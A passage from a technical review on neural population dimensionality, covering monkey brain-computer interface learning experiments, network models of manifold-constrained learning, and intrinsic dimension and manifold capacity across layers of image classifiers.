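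Perich returned to the issue in September 2026 and warned that dimensionality could become a "red herring" for neuroscience. Perich thinks the high and low figures probably don't really conflict, because they measure different things. Activity that needs 900 principal components may still have a much simpler intrinsic structure. The most useful definition depends on what the experimenter wants to know, and treating any one definition as a full account of neural computation would distract from the computation itself. Perich also expects both kinds of dimension to be higher than the early experiments suggested, because those experiments used such restricted tasks.

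The warning is sound, but the distinction between embedding and intrinsic dimension doesn't resolve every disagreement. It resolves the puzzle of the grid cells, but not the difference between the reaching monkeys and the seeing mice, because Fadanni and colleagues found that activity in the mice has a high intrinsic dimension too. The number of stimuli explains more of that difference than the definition of dimension does. Whether dimension levels off as researchers add neurons is a factual question about correlations, which better recordings could settle.

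Some measurements would distinguish a constraint from a description better than counting dimensions again. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the dimension for several window lengths, together with the correlation time, so that others can calculate the dimension that duration alone would produce. They also propose comparing the same neurons in two behavioural contexts. In their random network, the average responses can be similar in both contexts while the fluctuations around them point in quite different directions. If the fluctuations in a real circuit kept the same orientation where those in the random network would change, that would suggest organisation beyond random wiring.

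These comparisons still rely on the activity patterns an animal produces on its own. To find out whether it could produce others, an experimenter has to require them and see whether the animal can learn to produce them. Brain-computer interfaces make this possible.

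## Monkeys learning to steer a cursor: does the manifold limit what can be learned?

A brain-computer interface turns recorded neural activity into the movement of a device, such as a cursor on a screen. During an ordinary reach, many unrecorded neurons, the spinal cord and the muscles contribute to the movement, so nobody can say exactly what a given activity pattern does. With an interface, the experimenter writes the rule that converts activity into movement, called the decoder, and only the recorded neurons feed into it. The experimenter can choose a decoder that works only if the animal produces patterns it has never shown before, but doesn't overwrite the activity itself, as researchers can when they intervene on a language model.

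This tests whether the manifold constrains neural activity or only describes it. When a reward depends on producing activity outside the manifold, a monkey should find that about as easy as varying its activity inside the manifold if the manifold is only a description, and harder if it is a constraint.

### Two ways to scramble a decoder

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from the primary motor cortex of two monkeys, J and L, using grids of 96 electrodes. Each day they used 85 to 91 units. A unit is all the spikes recorded on one electrode, which may come from several neurons. The monkeys steered a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets and received juice if the cursor reached the target within 7.5 seconds.

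Each day began with a short calibration. The researchers applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that separates variation shared across units from variation private to each unit, and kept ten shared factors. They call the space spanned by these factors the "intrinsic manifold". Despite the name, it is flat, so ten is an embedding dimension in the sense used earlier. The best estimate of the number of factors ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8.

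The decoder worked in two steps. A matrix B turned the units' activity u into the ten factors, and a matrix G turned the factors into horizontal and vertical cursor velocity. (The decoder also carried over part of the previous velocity, which kept the cursor smooth.) Once a monkey was steering well, the researchers shuffled the decoder at one of two points:

familiar decoder: G B u

within-manifold perturbation: G P B u, where P reorders the ten factors

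outside-manifold perturbation: G B P′ u, where P′ reorders the units

A three-unit example shows why the position of the shuffle matters. Suppose two units always rise and fall together, while the third varies on its own. The manifold is then a plane, with one axis for the pair and one for the third unit. If the familiar decoder follows the third unit, a within-manifold change might make the cursor follow the pair, which the monkey can already raise and lower. An outside-manifold change might make it follow the difference between the paired units, which has always been zero, so the monkey would have to vary the two units separately. Sadtler and colleagues used milder changes than these, picking decoders that weren't too hard to use but still left something to learn.

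Monkey J had 600 trials with each new decoder and monkey L had 400. The researchers scored learning from success rate and speed, on a scale from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a full return to performance with the familiar decoder. The monkeys typically regained good control in 42 within-manifold sessions, but their performance mostly stayed impaired in 54 outside-manifold sessions. If the two kinds of decoder were equally learnable, a gap this large would arise less than once in a million for monkey J and less than once in a thousand for monkey L. When the familiar decoder returned after a within-manifold session, the monkeys were briefly clumsy, as people are when they take off distorting glasses. They showed no such clumsiness after an outside-manifold session, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing.

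To keep the outside-manifold decoders from being harder in some other way, Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds of decoder disrupted performance equally at the start, lay at similar angles to the familiar decoder and required similar changes in the tuning of single units. Monkey J still had more dimensions to search with the outside-manifold decoders, which shuffled 39 units on average, than with the within-manifold decoders, which shuffled ten factors. The researchers removed this difference for monkey L by putting the most active units into ten groups and shuffling the groups, which gave 10 factorial (3,628,800) possible decoders of each kind, and the gap in learning persisted.

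The ten dimensions need not be a property of motor cortex, because the monkeys were steering to only eight targets and the neural task complexity of such a simple task may account for much of the number. Sadtler and colleagues decline to make claims about the area's "true" dimensionality. Kalaska (2019), in *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*, adds that different methods of reducing dimensions look for different features in the same data, so the choice of method can affect the conclusion. The experiment partly avoids this problem because it tests whether the manifold predicts learning, not how much variance it captures. A subspace estimated from a few minutes of activity predicted what a monkey could learn in the next hour or two, whatever the reason it had ten dimensions.

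### Old patterns in new roles

Even inside the manifold, the monkeys learned less flexibly than they might have. The same laboratories later compared activity before and after within-manifold learning in three monkeys, and predicted the activity that each of three strategies would produce in the ten-dimensional space. The monkeys could shift their activity toward the patterns that the new decoder turned into the fastest movements. They could make larger changes in activity along factors whose influence on the cursor had shrunk, and smaller changes along those whose influence had grown. Or they could reuse their existing patterns for different targets, so that a pattern once used for "left" was now used for "up".

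The third prediction fitted best. For each pattern that appeared after learning, the researchers measured the distance to the most similar patterns from before learning, relative to the overall spread. The monkeys had produced almost no new patterns. This limited their performance, because some fast movements needed patterns that they didn't have, even though these patterns lay within the manifold and the units' normal firing range. The ten-dimensional subspace therefore includes patterns that a monkey can't produce at short notice.

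Reusing patterns to learn a new skill need not disrupt the old one. Activity has ten factors but controls only two cursor velocities, so it can change along eight directions without moving the cursor. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, found that monkeys use this freedom. After a monkey had learned a new decoder and returned to the familiar one, its activity remained suited to the new decoder without interfering with the familiar task, so the cursor's movement alone would not have revealed the new skill.

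With more time, monkeys can learn to produce activity patterns outside the manifold. In 2019 the group trained them on outside-manifold decoders over several days, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that new activity patterns appeared as the animals became skilled. Because the decoder determines how each pattern moves the cursor, the researchers could establish that the new patterns caused the improvement. So the manifold limits how fast a monkey learns a decoder, and perhaps what it can learn in an afternoon, but the limit isn't permanent. Sadtler and colleagues had already suggested that within-manifold learning resembles adapting a familiar movement, while outside-manifold learning resembles acquiring a new skill.

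The animal also needs a reason to change its neural activity. *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* reports an experiment in which people controlled an interface through electrodes on the scalp. Their activity patterns became easier to tell apart with a fixed decoder, but not with one that the researchers constantly refitted to the user's current activity.

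### Why new patterns take longer

Nobody can read out all the synapses of a monkey's motor cortex before and after a session, so explanations of the delay come from simulated networks. Wärnberg and Kumar (2019), in *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks*, proposed that patterns outside the manifold require far more rewiring. They simulated 1,000 neurons that communicate by spikes and hold two variables in memory. One matrix, R, reads the two variables from the neurons' activity, and another, E, feeds them back to the neurons, so the connection weights are

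W = E R

The columns of E set the directions in which activity varies, and R points in nearly the same directions. To rotate the activity within its manifold, multiply E by a 2 × 2 rotation Q and R by the reverse rotation Qᵀ. The two cancel:

E Q Qᵀ R = E R = W

Rearranging the activity within the manifold need not change the weights at all. To move the activity off the manifold, the rotation has to act on all 1,000 neurons, and the new weights, Q′ W Q′ᵀ, are generally very different from W. Simulations with three methods of building such networks supported this. The old and new weights correlated strongly after the two variables were swapped, but hardly at all after one half of the neurons was swapped with the other.

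The algebra explains slow learning outside the manifold better than quick learning within it. If within-manifold learning leaves W unchanged, something else must change during the hundreds of trials the monkeys needed. The obvious candidate is the input that specifies which pattern the network should produce.

Feulner and Clopath (2021), in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed into each other, to steer a cursor, then perturbed its decoder and retrained the recurrent weights. With perfect feedback about each unit's contribution to the error, the network learned both kinds of decoder equally well, with equally large weight changes. This only partly contradicts Wärnberg and Kumar's account. Their calculation is for moving the entire manifold, but steering a cursor in two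 dimensions requires only partial overlap with the new manifold, and Feulner and Clopath's network never realigned completely.

A gap between within-manifold and outside-manifold learning appeared when the feedback was noisy or withheld from some of the units. It was widest when the network had to learn the feedback by regressing its activity on the observed cursor movements. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as fifty for a within-manifold decoder, but the method failed for an outside-manifold decoder.

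The formula for linear regression shows why. Let D be the decoder, so that the cursor velocity is Du, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activity. The estimated feedback weights are

Σ Dᵀ (D Σ Dᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying by Σ leaves only directions in which activity already varies, whatever the decoder, so the estimated feedback can only push the network toward patterns on its existing manifold. Those patterns include the solution for a within-manifold decoder, but not for an outside-manifold decoder. Feulner and Clopath got around this problem by changing the decoder in small steps, much as experimenters do when they train monkeys over several days.

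*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026) describes a learning rule that keeps a running estimate of the main directions of activity, which define the manifold, and adjusts the decoder only along those directions. A rotation within the manifold left performance largely intact, but turning the decoder away from the manifold raised the error, more so at 90 degrees than at 45. Godin and Thivierge also trained networks to trace handwritten digits, and compared those confined to a low-dimensional subspace with those free to use all dimensions. By their fitted curves, doubling the learning rate cut the error by a factor of about 2.8 in the confined networks and 1.6 in the free ones, and the confined networks needed smaller weight changes.

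Godin and Thivierge's simulations are a good argument that low-dimensional activity makes learning easier for whatever reads it, but they are a weaker model of the monkeys. The decoder learns in the simulations, whereas in the experiment it was fixed and the monkey had to learn. The within-manifold change also did little harm in the simulations, but it badly disrupted the monkeys' control at first.

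In the most detailed alternative explanation, the learning happens outside motor cortex. Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026), in *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, kept their networks' recurrent weights fixed and retrained only the inputs, including the signal that carries the cursor's error. After 200 trials, the typical network had recovered 90% of its lost performance with within-manifold decoders and 40% with outside-manifold ones. When they retrained the recurrent weights instead, the networks learned both kinds of decoder almost perfectly and reorganised their activity far more than monkeys do.

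In the simulations in *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning*, reassigning existing inputs to different targets greatly changed the activity for each target but not the overall covariance, whereas local weight changes did alter the covariance. Since the monkeys kept their old repertoire of activity patterns, the evidence favours changed inputs as the main mechanism within a session. Rewiring within motor cortex remains a reasonable guess for learning over days.

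Gurnani and colleagues also explain why some within-manifold decoders are much harder to learn than others, which the manifold can't explain. In their model, the difficulty depends on controllability, or how easily inputs can push activity in the direction the decoder reads. Controllability and the required change in the feedback-driven flow of activity together explained about half of the variation in learning speed. Geometric measures, such as the variance along the new decoder, explained about a fifth to a quarter.

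They also varied the number of independent feedback signals reaching the network. Networks with four signals had difficulty learning outside-manifold decoders, while those with twelve learned both inside- and outside-manifold decoders well. Yet both groups had similarly low-dimensional activity during the original task, so a researcher who measured only the eigenspectrum could not have predicted which networks would learn the outside-manifold decoders well.

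### Paths that run one way

A monkey's control over its neural activity depends on how that activity flows from one pattern to the next, so the monkey might be able to produce every pattern along a path but not in a different order. Theorists have long built networks whose connections carry activity along set paths, an idea that Carnegie Mellon University traces to the physicist John Hopfield. It had been unclear whether the brain works this way.

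*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) describes a direct test by the same group. The researchers recorded the natural time course of activity in the motor cortex, then used the interface to challenge monkeys to change it, including by producing the same activity in reverse, but the monkeys couldn't. In a commentary on the experiment, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) compares this to a tennis player whose serve stops improving despite hours of practice. The timescale also fits, since the experiment found that the time course can't change rapidly. Monkeys also seemed unable to produce outside-manifold patterns until they had days to practise, so longer training might loosen this limit as well.

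The monkey can easily follow the path in one direction but cannot follow it in reverse. No count of dimensions could have revealed this limit, because none depends on the order of the points.

Other interface experiments suggest how rigid the paths are. Athalye and Khanna found that in animals, neural activity follows the same rules of flow during different cursor movements, which fits a circuit with fixed dynamics. But Yin and Andersen (2025) studied people's cursor movements lasting from a fraction of a second to several seconds, and found that long movements sustain activity in motor cortex and in effect pause the flow. The two findings are compatible, because pausing on a path is different from reversing along it. However, they count against the idea that activity in motor cortex must run to the end once started.

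### Whether learning adds dimensions or removes them

Gurnani and Cayco Gajic's review, *Signatures of task learning in neural representations*, covers reports that learning raises the dimension of neural activity, as one might expect if monkeys can acquire new patterns, and reports that learning lowers it. Much of the disagreement goes away once one accounts for the task and for where and when the researchers measured.

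In motor cortex and connected areas, learning a skill often lowers the dimension of task-related activity. Part of this drop may simply reflect that practised movements vary less between attempts and that simple tasks need few dimensions. Lower dimension may also help, because a compact code is easier to read despite noise and leaves room for other skills. In the prefrontal cortex of primates, representations of stimuli became more compact as the animals learned which ones predicted a reward. The researchers attributed this to the benefits of generalising and the energy that neural activity uses.

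In other tasks, it helps to keep signals separate. Gurnani and Cayco Gajic describe recordings from auditory cortex in which the memory of an earlier sound moved, during a sound sequence, onto axes at right angles to those for incoming sounds. Keeping the two separate takes more dimensions than letting them overlap. So activity may gain dimensions in an area that has to distinguish many situations and lose them in an area that has to issue one reliable command, even in the same animal on the same day.

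Randomness in training is another cause of compression, seen in artificial networks. Recurrent networks often learn better if their activity starts out high-dimensional, but training on small, random batches of examples tends to reduce its dimensionality later, particularly around the moment of decision. The random variation in weight updates favours representations that are robust to small disturbances. It is unknown whether synapses in a brain produce the same effect, since they can't follow the training algorithm exactly.

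The stage of learning matters in animals too. In one interface experiment covered by the review, much of the early cursor control came from variation private to single neurons. Over many trials, the monkeys shifted to variation shared across neurons. High-dimensional activity may help an animal search for something that works early in learning, and the animal can then drop most of that variety.

This shift can greatly lower the participation ratio without removing a single shared factor. Take 90 neurons of equal variance, and let one common factor account for a share s of each neuron's variance, with the rest private. Any two neurons then have a correlation of s, and the earlier formula gives

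PR = 90 / (1 + 89s²)

With s = 0.1 the participation ratio is about 48, and with s = 0.5 it is about 4. Factor analysis, which sets private variation aside, would ideally find one dimension in both cases. Two laboratories using these different measures could therefore record the same monkey as it learns and disagree about whether the dimensionality of its neural activity had collapsed or stayed the same.

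Because the experimenters knew the decoder, they could run the private and shared parts of the activity through it separately. They found that the shared part alone moved the cursor faster and more directly, which links the compression to better control. The fall in the participation ratio could not establish that link by itself, because the same fall could have occurred if the monkey was getting drowsy and its neurons were increasingly firing in unison.

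## Image classifiers: how dimension changes across layers and during training

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, restart its training from the same weights, or train it on deliberately scrambled answers, none of which is possible with a monkey's cortex. Image classifiers were among the first large networks they studied this way with manifold methods. A classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers and scores each category it covers, such as "dog" or "teapot".

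Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that one network's 512-unit representation of faces had an intrinsic dimension of 16, and that another network's 512-unit representation of general photographs had an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained another network to map each representation onto that many coordinates. With 19 coordinates instead of 512, accuracy on 100 categories of photographs fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 coordinates kept most, but not all, of the information about category.

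### Up, then down

A year later, *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in about 1,000 categories. The networks were AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets with up to 152 layers. For each of the seven largest categories, the researchers used 500 images to estimate the dimension of the activity at several depths. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about 20 to 40% of the way through the network, then fell to roughly ten at the output. The estimate rose less in AlexNet.

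Ansuini and colleagues treat ten dimensions as a lower limit for 1,000 categories, because ten yes-or-no variables can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. But the limit holds only for variables with two values, since a thousand clusters could lie one after another along a single curve, which has one dimension.

The most practical result was that networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer, just before the category scores, did better on unseen images. Using about 2,000 training images from all categories, the researchers estimated dimensions from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. These estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct category is not among the network's five highest-scoring categories. Among the five ResNets, the correlation was 0.99.

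An auditor could in principle use this to judge how well a network handles new images without a labelled test set. But fourteen networks are a small sample, and they differed in depth and design as well as dimension. Even if the measure separates AlexNet from a ResNet, it may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a sound ResNet from a faulty copy.

In VGG-16's last hidden layer, capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components, which are straight axes, while TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. To check that the gap wasn't an estimation error, Ansuini and colleagues generated a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance matrix as the real activity. TwoNN gave a far higher value for this cloud, and the value kept growing with the number of points, whereas the estimate for the real activity was stable. The real activity therefore has structure that the covariance matrix doesn't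 capture, as expected if it lies on a curved manifold.

The straight-axis count also failed to distinguish a trained VGG-16 from one with random weights, because its profile across layers was similar in both. TwoNN did distinguish them, since its estimate stayed nearly constant from the first layer to the last in the network with random weights.

### Whether a layer can add dimensions

Ansuini and colleagues suspected that irrelevant variation in the images caused the early rise. They tested this on a small network and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by adding a random amount of brightness uniformly to each image. The estimated dimension of the images themselves fell from about 13 to about 3, even though the images now varied in an additional way. The network still classified about 98% of digits correctly. The dimension of its representations now rose in the early layers before falling,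 which it had not done with the original digits.

Dimension estimates from finite samples can be too low when the data vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, a strip of paper a metre long and a millimetre wide looks like a line if it is sampled every few centimetres, but a wider strip looks two-dimensional. Large differences in brightness stretch the cloud of images in the same way. The early layers undo this stretching, which can raise the estimate even if the true dimension stays the same. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes this point about finite samples, and finds that the dimension falls steadily with depth in its own synthetic data.

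*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from layer to layer. Around a typical point on a d-dimensional manifold, the share of the data within a small distance r shrinks as r^d. The standard layers of an image classifier stretch distances by at most some factor L, so all the data within r of the point lands within Lr of the point's new position. The share of the data within Lr there is therefore at least as large as the original share. It can't shrink faster than r^d, so the new dimension is at most d.

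The proof applies in the limit of ever smaller distances, which no finite set of images reaches. A rising estimate can still correctly describe the cloud of points at the spacing of the available images. But it isn't the number of coordinates needed to locate a point, so it is misleading to say that the network's first layers expand the dimension of its input.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance spreads over straight axes. In convolutional networks and other image models, the estimates changed across layers in much the same way as the entropy of the eigenspectrum, whose exponential is the effective rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian cloud had the same covariance as the activity in VGG-16 but a very different estimate. A more cautious reading is that TwoNN responds to both the spread of variance and curvature, so we can't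 tell from a change in the estimate which of them changed.

### What training changes

A month after Ansuini and colleagues posted their results, *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues, June 2019) compared networks before and after training. One network classified pictures of clothing, and the other, a ResNet, classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The paper reports that dimensionality expands in the early layers and shrinks in the late layers. It calls these two stages phases, but they are not periods of training.

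At the scale of nearest neighbours, training slightly raised the dimension in early layers and lowered it considerably in late ones. At a larger scale, the clothing network showed the same pattern, but the ResNet's dimension rose in every layer. The ResNet still classified 87.6% of test photographs correctly, so a network can learn a task well even when some measures of its dimension rise in every layer.

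Ansuini and colleagues followed a VGG-16 as it trained on CIFAR-10. The dimension of its last hidden layer dropped sharply at first and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting (improving on training images at the expense of new ones). A rise in dimension late in training is therefore not a reliable warning sign of overfitting.

Recanatesi and colleagues trace the compression in late layers to the random variation in weight updates that comes from training on small batches. Consider one output that adds up hidden activities h₁, h₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, …, and should equal y. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs each weight, the average squared error is

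(y − Σ wⱼhⱼ)² + σ² Σ hⱼ²

The second term penalises all activity, whether or not it affects the output. Suppose two hidden units have equal output weights, so that only the sum of their activities affects the output. Training can then make the two activities equal, which lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy and removes the axis along which they differed. If the task requires that axis, the first term preserves it.

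The researchers tested the prediction in a seven-layer network with 200 units per layer. Adding noise to the weights during training and using smaller batches both strengthened the compression. Doubling the layer width in the network that classified clothing hardly changed the dimension, which suggests that the task and the training method matter more than the number of units.

### What a flat boundary can separate

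A low dimension doesn't guarantee that a classifier can tell categories apart. Two curves are each one-dimensional, but they can be so intertwined that no flat boundary separates them. Image classifiers usually end with flat boundaries. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) worked out which shapes such a boundary can separate.

In a layer of N units, the activity patterns for all pictures of dogs form one manifold, and those for all pictures of teapots form another. If each of P categories is randomly labeled plus or minus, a plane through the origin may separate all the plus manifolds from all the minus manifolds. The manifold capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which such a plane almost always exists.

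Simple counting gives the answer at two extremes. At one extreme, each manifold is a single point, because the layer responds identically to every picture of a dog. If the points are in general position, the number of labellings that a plane can separate is

2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points and two units this is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, half of the 16 possible labellings. The share is always one half at P = 2N, and in a large layer it drops from nearly all to nearly none around that value. The capacity is therefore 2.

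At the other extreme, each manifold is a flat sheet with D dimensions and no edges. An endless sheet stays on one side of a plane only if it runs parallel to the plane, which imposes D conditions per category and PD in total. The N − PD dimensions left over have to separate P points, so P can be at most 2(N − PD), and

α = 2 / (1 + 2D)

With D = 20, a layer needs about 20 units per category. If it reduced each category to a point, it would need one unit for every two categories.

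Real manifolds lie in between. For any one labelling, the position of the best plane depends on at most one point from each manifold, its anchor point. When the labels or the other manifolds change, the anchor point moves. Chung and colleagues define a manifold's radius R by how far its anchor points spread relative to the distance of its centre, and its dimension D by how many directions they spread in. This D is a third kind of dimension, and it can be well below the number of axes that the covariance matrix suggests, because it gives weight only to points that matter for a boundary. When D is large and the manifolds aren't too small, the capacity is approximately

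α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

Chung and Abbott point out that different shapes can have the same capacity. A dimension of 20 with a radius of 0.8 gives a capacity of 0.128, and so does a dimension of 10 with a radius of 1.9. Measuring dimension alone therefore doesn't show how separable the categories are.

The formula assumes that the manifolds lie in unrelated positions. Half of all random labellings put dogs and wolves on opposite sides, and if their centres are close together, a plane has little room to pass between them. Correlation between centres therefore lowers the capacity, which is an average over all ways of dividing the categories into two groups. The correlation can still help with a particular task, such as telling animals from vehicles.

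### Capacity in trained and untrained networks

The first detailed application to large classifiers was *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* by Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020). In AlexNet, the dimension of ImageNet categories fell from more than 80 near the input to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their radius fell from more than 1.4 to 0.8. By the formula above, capacity rises from about 0.019 to 0.128, nearly sevenfold. The change in dimension accounts for a factor of 4 and the change in radius for a factor of 1.7.

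Cohen and colleagues made a similar comparison using simulated balls in place of the real manifolds. When they let the dimension fall but kept the radius at its value in the pixels, the balls had about 55% of the real manifolds' capacity in the last layers. The rough formula gives 59%. By both calculations, the fall in dimension is the main reason capacity improves.

The same architecture with random weights improved capacity very little. Shuffling images between categories entirely removed the trained network's improvement, so the improvement came from the grouping the network had learned. Centre correlations also fell across the layers of the trained network, but generally not across those of the untrained one.

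A single operation often improved some of these measures and worsened others. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, usually reduced the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Pooling, which summarises small neighbouring patches of the image, reduced the radius and dimension but tended to raise the correlations. The operations improved all three measures only when they were combined and the weights were trained.

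Absolute capacities are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how many images represent each category. With M images per category, even randomly grouped points have a capacity of 2/M, which is 0.2 for ten images. Cohen and colleagues therefore divide capacity by this baseline. They found that it grew from about the baseline in the pixels to ten times the baseline in the last layers. Radius and dimension hardly changed once a sample included more than several hundred units, which helps with larger models because researchers need not analyse a whole layer.

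Cohen and colleagues could also alter the geometry directly, because every activation is accessible. Enlarging each manifold around its centre without changing its shape lowered the capacity. Randomising the positions of the centres raised it, especially in the early layers. These interventions show that geometry determines separability within a layer, but they don't test whether a network with better geometry does better on new images.

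### Lazy and rich learning

A network can fit its training data while its hidden layers hardly change, which researchers call lazy learning. For example, if you multiply a network's output by 100 before training, a weight change a hundredth as large has the same effect on the output, so the network can reach the correct answers before its internal features change noticeably. In rich learning, the hidden layers change to represent features that the task requires.

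The difference can be large even in a small problem. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) gave networks the sine and cosine of two angles, so the inputs lay on a torus. The correct answer was 1 if exactly one angle lay in the upper half of its circle and 0 otherwise, so only the signs of the two sines mattered.

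Networks that started with small weights learned richly. They learned to ignore the cosines, had a low participation ratio, and answered correctly in a region of the torus that the researchers had left out of training. Networks that started with large weights learned lazily, kept high-dimensional activity and failed in that region. A network that ignores the cosine treats the angles θ and 180° − θ as equivalent, because they have the same sine. A rich network can therefore answer correctly for an unseen angle if it has trained on that angle's mirror image. The benefit depends on which dimensions the network discards, since one that discarded the sines would be just as low-dimensional but unable to do the task.

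In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) ask whether the labels "lazy" and "rich" are enough to describe feature learning. They varied a scale factor on the output of small two-layer networks and image classifiers such as VGG-11 to move training gradually from lazy to rich. Accuracy on test images rises in both regimes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Researchers usually measure how far the weights have moved instead, but they can't do this in a brain. Chou and colleagues use the increase in manifold capacity, which can be measured from activity alone. They report that this increase tracked the degree of richness better than conventional measures in a wide range of settings.

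They also tracked the manifolds' radius, dimension and alignment with one another. These measures showed distinct stages of training, and networks with different degrees of richness made their categories separable in different ways. For example, by the formula for capacity, a network whose manifolds have a dimension of 40 and a radius of 1 can double its capacity by halving the dimension or by shrinking the radius to 0.58. A test of whether the features changed would classify both as rich learning.

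Combining several geometric measures is more promising for inspecting models than counting dimensions alone, because it can show when two networks with equal accuracy have learned in different ways. But someone must first define the categories, which is easy for labelled photographs and much harder for an unknown fault.

### Does compression cause generalisation?

Recanatesi and colleagues give an intuitive reason why compression might help a network generalise, or do well on cases outside the training set. Learning the structure of a low-dimensional cloud takes fewer examples, so a readout trained on one should need less data. But they note that, to their knowledge, nobody had established a formal link between the dimension of a network's representations and its generalisation.

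Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST digits and trained the same small network on them. It memorised the training set perfectly, but the dimension of its activity grew through the second half of the layers, almost to the maximum that the output layer allowed, whereas the dimension fell in the network trained on correct labels. They conclude that a rise in dimension across the final layers could be used to recognise a network trained on inconsistent data, even without a test set.

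This would be a useful audit, at least for a fault as severe as completely random labels. It doesn't show that low dimension causes good generalisation, because the labels affect both. The network can discard the differences between pictures of a "7" when they all share a label. If the labels are random, it has to keep those differences to memorise the labels, and there is no rule to learn that would work on new digits.

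In some results, accuracy and dimension do not change together. When Recanatesi and colleagues doubled the width of the layers in the clothing network, accuracy rose by 2.1% while the dimension barely changed. In the brightness experiment, the estimated dimension of the input fell by three quarters, and the network still classified about 98% of digits correctly. Rajpal and Goodman, whose own experiment appears below, cite earlier findings that networks can generalise without compressing their inputs, and that too much compression can make a representation less useful for other tasks.

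The dimension of a trained network's last hidden layer can't by itself determine how well the network generalises. Suppose we add 1,000 units to that layer in a trained classifier, each computing a random function of the previous layer, and set their outgoing weights to zero. The new units can greatly raise the layer's dimension, but the network still gives exactly the same answer to every possible image. A developer could therefore change the result of an audit based on dimension without changing the model's behaviour.

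Compression could still matter during training by steering the weights towards solutions that work on new data. In their noise experiments, Recanatesi and colleagues manipulated compression during training, but they compared dimensions, not accuracy on new images. Brandon and colleagues tested on unseen inputs, but they varied the size of the initial weights, which affects many aspects of learning besides dimension.

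The task can also control the dimension. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained deep networks to predict an agent's next position from its current position and the size of its step. Each position and each step had its own input unit, so the input did not indicate which positions were neighbours. The last hidden layer's activity stayed high-dimensional when the longest step was short, but collapsed onto an ordered curve matching the environment's layout when the longest step was large enough relative to the number of positions.

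In a simplified circular version of the task, Ratzon and Barak derive the dimension of the best linear predictor, using a participation ratio of singular values. For 100 positions, their formula gives about 32 when steps are at most 1 and about 1.6 when steps are at most 25. Networks can reach perfect accuracy with or without the ordered curve, so training accuracy can't be used to tell which solution a network has found. The basic experiment also can't test whether the ordered solution generalises better, because the training set included every valid combination of position and step.

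Rajpal and Goodman (2026) make the most direct claim that generalisation needs a low-dimensional representation, in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random connections. To make its ten-dimensional input signal, they placed a three-dimensional system, such as the chaotic Lorenz attractor, in a random orientation and added noise. The network had to predict the signal's next value. With a trained bottleneck layer between the reservoir and the output, it could do this for new orientations and for three systems absent from training. Without the bottleneck, it fitted the training data but failed on the new orientations and the new systems.

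The best bottleneck was ten units wide, as wide as the input, and narrower ones did worse. Activity in the ten units was still effectively three-dimensional, which Rajpal and Goodman take as evidence that the network had recovered the underlying systems. But a bottleneck of this width doesn't restrict what the network can compute. Both the bottleneck and the output layer are linear, and the output has ten coordinates. Without the bottleneck, the prediction would still be ten weighted sums of reservoir activity, and ten intermediate units are enough to compute any such prediction.

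The benefit must then come from how the network learned. Rajpal and Goodman trained only the bottleneck by backpropagation, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce the error. They fitted the output layer by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Removing the bottleneck therefore removed both the only stage that learned its own features and any pressure towards low dimension. Training a direct readout by backpropagation on the same signals would help to separate these two explanations.

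## The path of training itself: how many dimensions weights and predictions move through

A network with a million weights is a point in a space with a million axes, and each training update moves the point a little. In principle, every update could move it in a new direction. Since 2018, several groups have reported that training uses far fewer directions than that, although part of this finding comes from how they measured it.

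Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from small random batches of training examples, so its steps are noisy.

### Steep directions

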